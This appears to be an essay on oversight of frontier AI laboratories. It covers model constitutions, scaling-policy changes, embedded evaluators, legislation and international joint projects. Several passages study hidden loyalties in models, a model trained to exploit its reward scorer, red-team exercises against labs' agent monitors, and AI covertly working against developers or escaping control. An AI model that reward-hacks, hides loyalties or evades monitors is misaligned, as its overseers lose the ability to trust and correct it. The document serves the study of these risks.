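Making Claude's constitution harder to amend would help it bind whoever controls the research system, but would also preserve its mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to do this, since the document is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have asked. Anthropic could compromise by requiring outside approval only for changes to the clauses on illegitimate power, though an outsider would still have to check that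 the training matched the text.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies less on the model's political judgment. It ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's basic rules above those of developers and users. The October 2025 version opens with "red-line principles", including commitments that humanity should control how AI is used and that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. These are mainly promises about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of society's good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

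This is a fair objection to Anthropic's approach, in which Claude's idea of legitimacy comes from Anthropic. But a model that defers more to the chain of command is presumably less likely to refuse an order from the top.

Both approaches are weakest for systems that never leave the company. Anyone can test whether the public version of Claude will help plan a coup, but outsiders cannot run that test on an internal research system. Anthropic applies its constitution to its mainstream, generally available models, and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In the discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commenter imagined a public chatbot trained to support democracy while a more powerful internal model, used for research, security and lobbying, followed a specification that put the company's interests first. The commenter wanted OpenAI to publish the specifications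 of internally deployed models too, and to commit to keep doing so.

### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, several times since first publishing it in September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old commitment. A marked-up PDF linked from its website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not highlight it.

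Anthropic made the larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer committed to pausing when it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Defenders of the change can argue that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one overtake it, which is close to Leike's reason in 2023 for not relying on a halt.

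Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so the delay probably put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The delay is better evidence of good faith than another promise would have been, but nobody outside Anthropic had required it or could extend it.

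Anthropic also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days. Safety work is exempt, so the rule does not delay automated alignment research. The exemption makes sense if the rule is meant to let safety catch up, but staff have to decide which work counts as safety, and research on training a model to follow instructions could count as both safety and capabilities work.

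### Divided access and hidden loyalties

A laboratory could require several people to approve changes to training data or the use of a model without its usual safeguards, so that no one could misuse the system alone. Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2025 that laboratories keep records of how people use their most capable systems, audit new models for hidden loyalties, and share access among several parties. Such measures bind a chief executive only if he cannot appoint all the approvers, exempt himself or delete the records.

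Auditors could probably find some hidden loyalties if they had enough access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit faults in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The experiment did not test loyalty to a person, and a powerful executive would presumably hide such a loyalty more carefully. Even so, it suggests that an auditor's chances depend heavily on how much access the laboratory gives.

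The monitoring that laboratories already do targets AI agents rather than the people who control them. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which METR staff tried to get past the systems that watch AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety group. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. Fixing them would make it harder for an agent to deceive its operators, but would help much less against an operator who ordered the agent to do something wrong, because an obedient agent might not trigger an alarm.

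### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators could notice what employees are afraid to report. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He immediately committed Anthropic to the idea, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

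By December Anthropic and OpenAI both had evaluators at work or under contract, on very different terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines those agreements in detail.

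| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Model architecture and customer data are off limits; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
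| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI made similar complaints. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into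 the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

Access at Anthropic is better, and the company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. But Anthropic can still choose its evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, is less exposed to that conflict.

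A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He adds that the comparison with banking counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A small team can still discourage wrongdoing if nobody knows where it will look next. But METR lacks bank supervisors' legal power to punish. Its strongest sanction is to publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

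METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which reviewed the August version of the same section in November. But in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, which relied partly on internal documents and interviews that the company supplied, METR (2025) warned that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, with the highest level reserved for continuous checks that would hold up even if the company lied. None of the terms in the table comes near that level.

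### Which results outsiders can check

Even honest evaluators with good access would find some alignment research harder to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research involves running experiments, such as training a model to lie and measuring how often a detector catches it. Conceptual research involves arguing about questions that an experiment cannot settle directly, such as why a detector that works on today's models should still work on a much more capable one. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate empirical work about as well as other science. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate, since experts have argued about some of these questions for years without converging.

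He has since joined Anthropic, though he states in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself. His distinction helps show what a company can prove to outsiders. Anthropic's study of agents that corrected ten faults is mostly empirical, and other researchers can rerun the published software on other models. Anthropic also released Petri, a tool for testing a model's alignment. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to look for signs that models would sabotage AI research. If the institute's results differed from Anthropic's, the two could look for the cause.

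If Anthropic claimed that a new system was safe enough to direct most of its research, experiments could support the claim, but Anthropic would also have to argue that the system would behave as well with more power and less supervision. An outsider could not settle that by rerunning code. Audits for hidden loyalties have the same problem when they find nothing, because the auditor then has to argue that the search was good enough. If the auditor does find a hidden loyalty, they can demonstrate it to anyone.

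Carlsmith hopes that empirical research can help with this too. Researchers could use it to make automated researchers more trustworthy and to test ways of judging conceptual work, perhaps on questions with known answers. This is plausible, but it mainly helps people who can run the tests. A public that cannot follow the argument has to rely on an evaluator it trusts, and under the voluntary arrangements the company chooses the evaluator.

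### Whether the law reaches inside a laboratory

Even a perfect evaluation would not make a company stop. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz quoted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It binds nobody, but it came from the people whose refusal would matter most before automation replaces them.

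In his September essay, Amodei called for democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He noted that some useful agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A much weaker agreement followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

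Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord specifies neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

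The accord could also miss an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's aim of ensuring that each company's technology "behaves as intended", and such an AI would behave just as the chief executive intended. The four layers could catch an AI that disobeyed its developers, but they could catch this one only if the auditor or the board committee asked whose intentions the controls served. The board committee is better placed than the auditor to act on the answer, though OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that a board may still lose a dispute with its chief executive.

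Several states have gone further than the accord. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists three state measures that Anthropic supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which adds an audit requirement. A legally required audit is harder to cancel than a voluntary one. But if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan, the company still sets the standards, and Buchanan and Keohane wanted outsiders to be able to contest those standards. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic will submit one document to comply with the law and follow another if it has to.

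California's law covers AI that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments. This is more than the law required when Davidson and colleagues wrote, though the summaries go to officials, not the public. The law defines catastrophic risk by large numbers of casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, such as one involving weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes its developer's control. A model that quietly passed on a loyalty to its controller might not meet this definition, because it would still be under control and might hurt no one for years.

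The European Union's AI Act covers less of this. Its obligations for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to build its next commercial one might fall outside that exemption, but the wording is ambiguous.

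Amodei's (2026) second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed American legislation that would cover much more of what happens inside a laboratory. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and the government could block unsafe ones (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). They would also have to give evaluators employee-like access. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, and an agency could extend that period. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

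Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, objected in comments reported by Freedom Bunker that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expected large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones. His first objection extends the regress to the regulators. It has less force against an agency that has only veto power. Amodei's model in an earlier essay was the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an airliner but can't take over flying it. Courts can also review an agency's decision, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint its head. The second objection is harder to answer, since the companies know far more about the technology than any official does, and an agency would probably have to hire from them.

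Progressive lawmakers thought Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. At the start of December 2026, the bill had not become law and Amodei's plan was still an outline. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump created on 4 October had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report was not due until February.

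### Shared ownership

Several governments could share control of the research system, as an alternative to regulating a single controller. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggest a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built and owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States supplied most of the technology and began with about 61 per cent of the votes, in proportion to its investment. On important questions, however, it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5 per cent, and the partners could not settle those questions without the United States.

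MacAskill and Hadshar prefer this model to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI, like satellites but unlike particle physics, would have great commercial value. The model also shows that a leading country may accept partners when it gains money and influence from them. It is useful for legitimacy because partners with votes can refuse. If a joint project owned an automated researcher, giving its successor new loyalties could require the same kind of majority.

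Votes would do little to restrain a member that could take over the machines. Most of the chips might be in the United States, where the president could send troops to seize them. Members could spread the data centres across several countries and divide the cryptographic keys to the model's weights so that no single government could run the model. This would make the project slower and more expensive, and members would still need auditors to check that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

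People use "CERN for AI" to describe quite different plans. CERN's member states each have one vote in its council, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A similar institute would suit alignment research, particularly empirical work, because scientists everywhere could use and test its findings. By contrast, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a highly secure international body that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, with a worldwide moratorium on everyone else. That would bring back the coercion of rivals, although under a mandate from governments.

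It would also put all the most powerful AI in one place. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar, Tom Davidson and MacAskill argue that merging Western projects would probably make extreme concentration of power more likely, because separate companies compete with one another and a government can check them from outside. In a state-run project, the regulator and the owner might be the same people, and a president who controlled the project would also command an army.

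Defenders of a joint project can answer that private companies are already concentrating power, and that a group of states would at least include members with opposing interests. Whether that helps depends on how close the competitors are when the project starts. A project founded while several laboratories are roughly level could bind its members before any of them knew who would benefit from cheating, but a company or country already far ahead would have little reason to give its partners a veto. Several competing projects under joint rules might avoid both problems, but would be harder to supervise than one.

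Neither an Intelsat for AGI nor MAGIC existed by December 2026, but there was some public funding for alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, partly through contributions from OpenAI and other companies. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least a billion dollars in AI safety over five years. Publicly funded researchers can publish methods that no company owns, and a company cannot reassign those researchers to its next product. But they would still need access from the laboratories to test their methods on the most capable systems. Four developers gave METR temporary access to their best internal models in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they all did so voluntarily.
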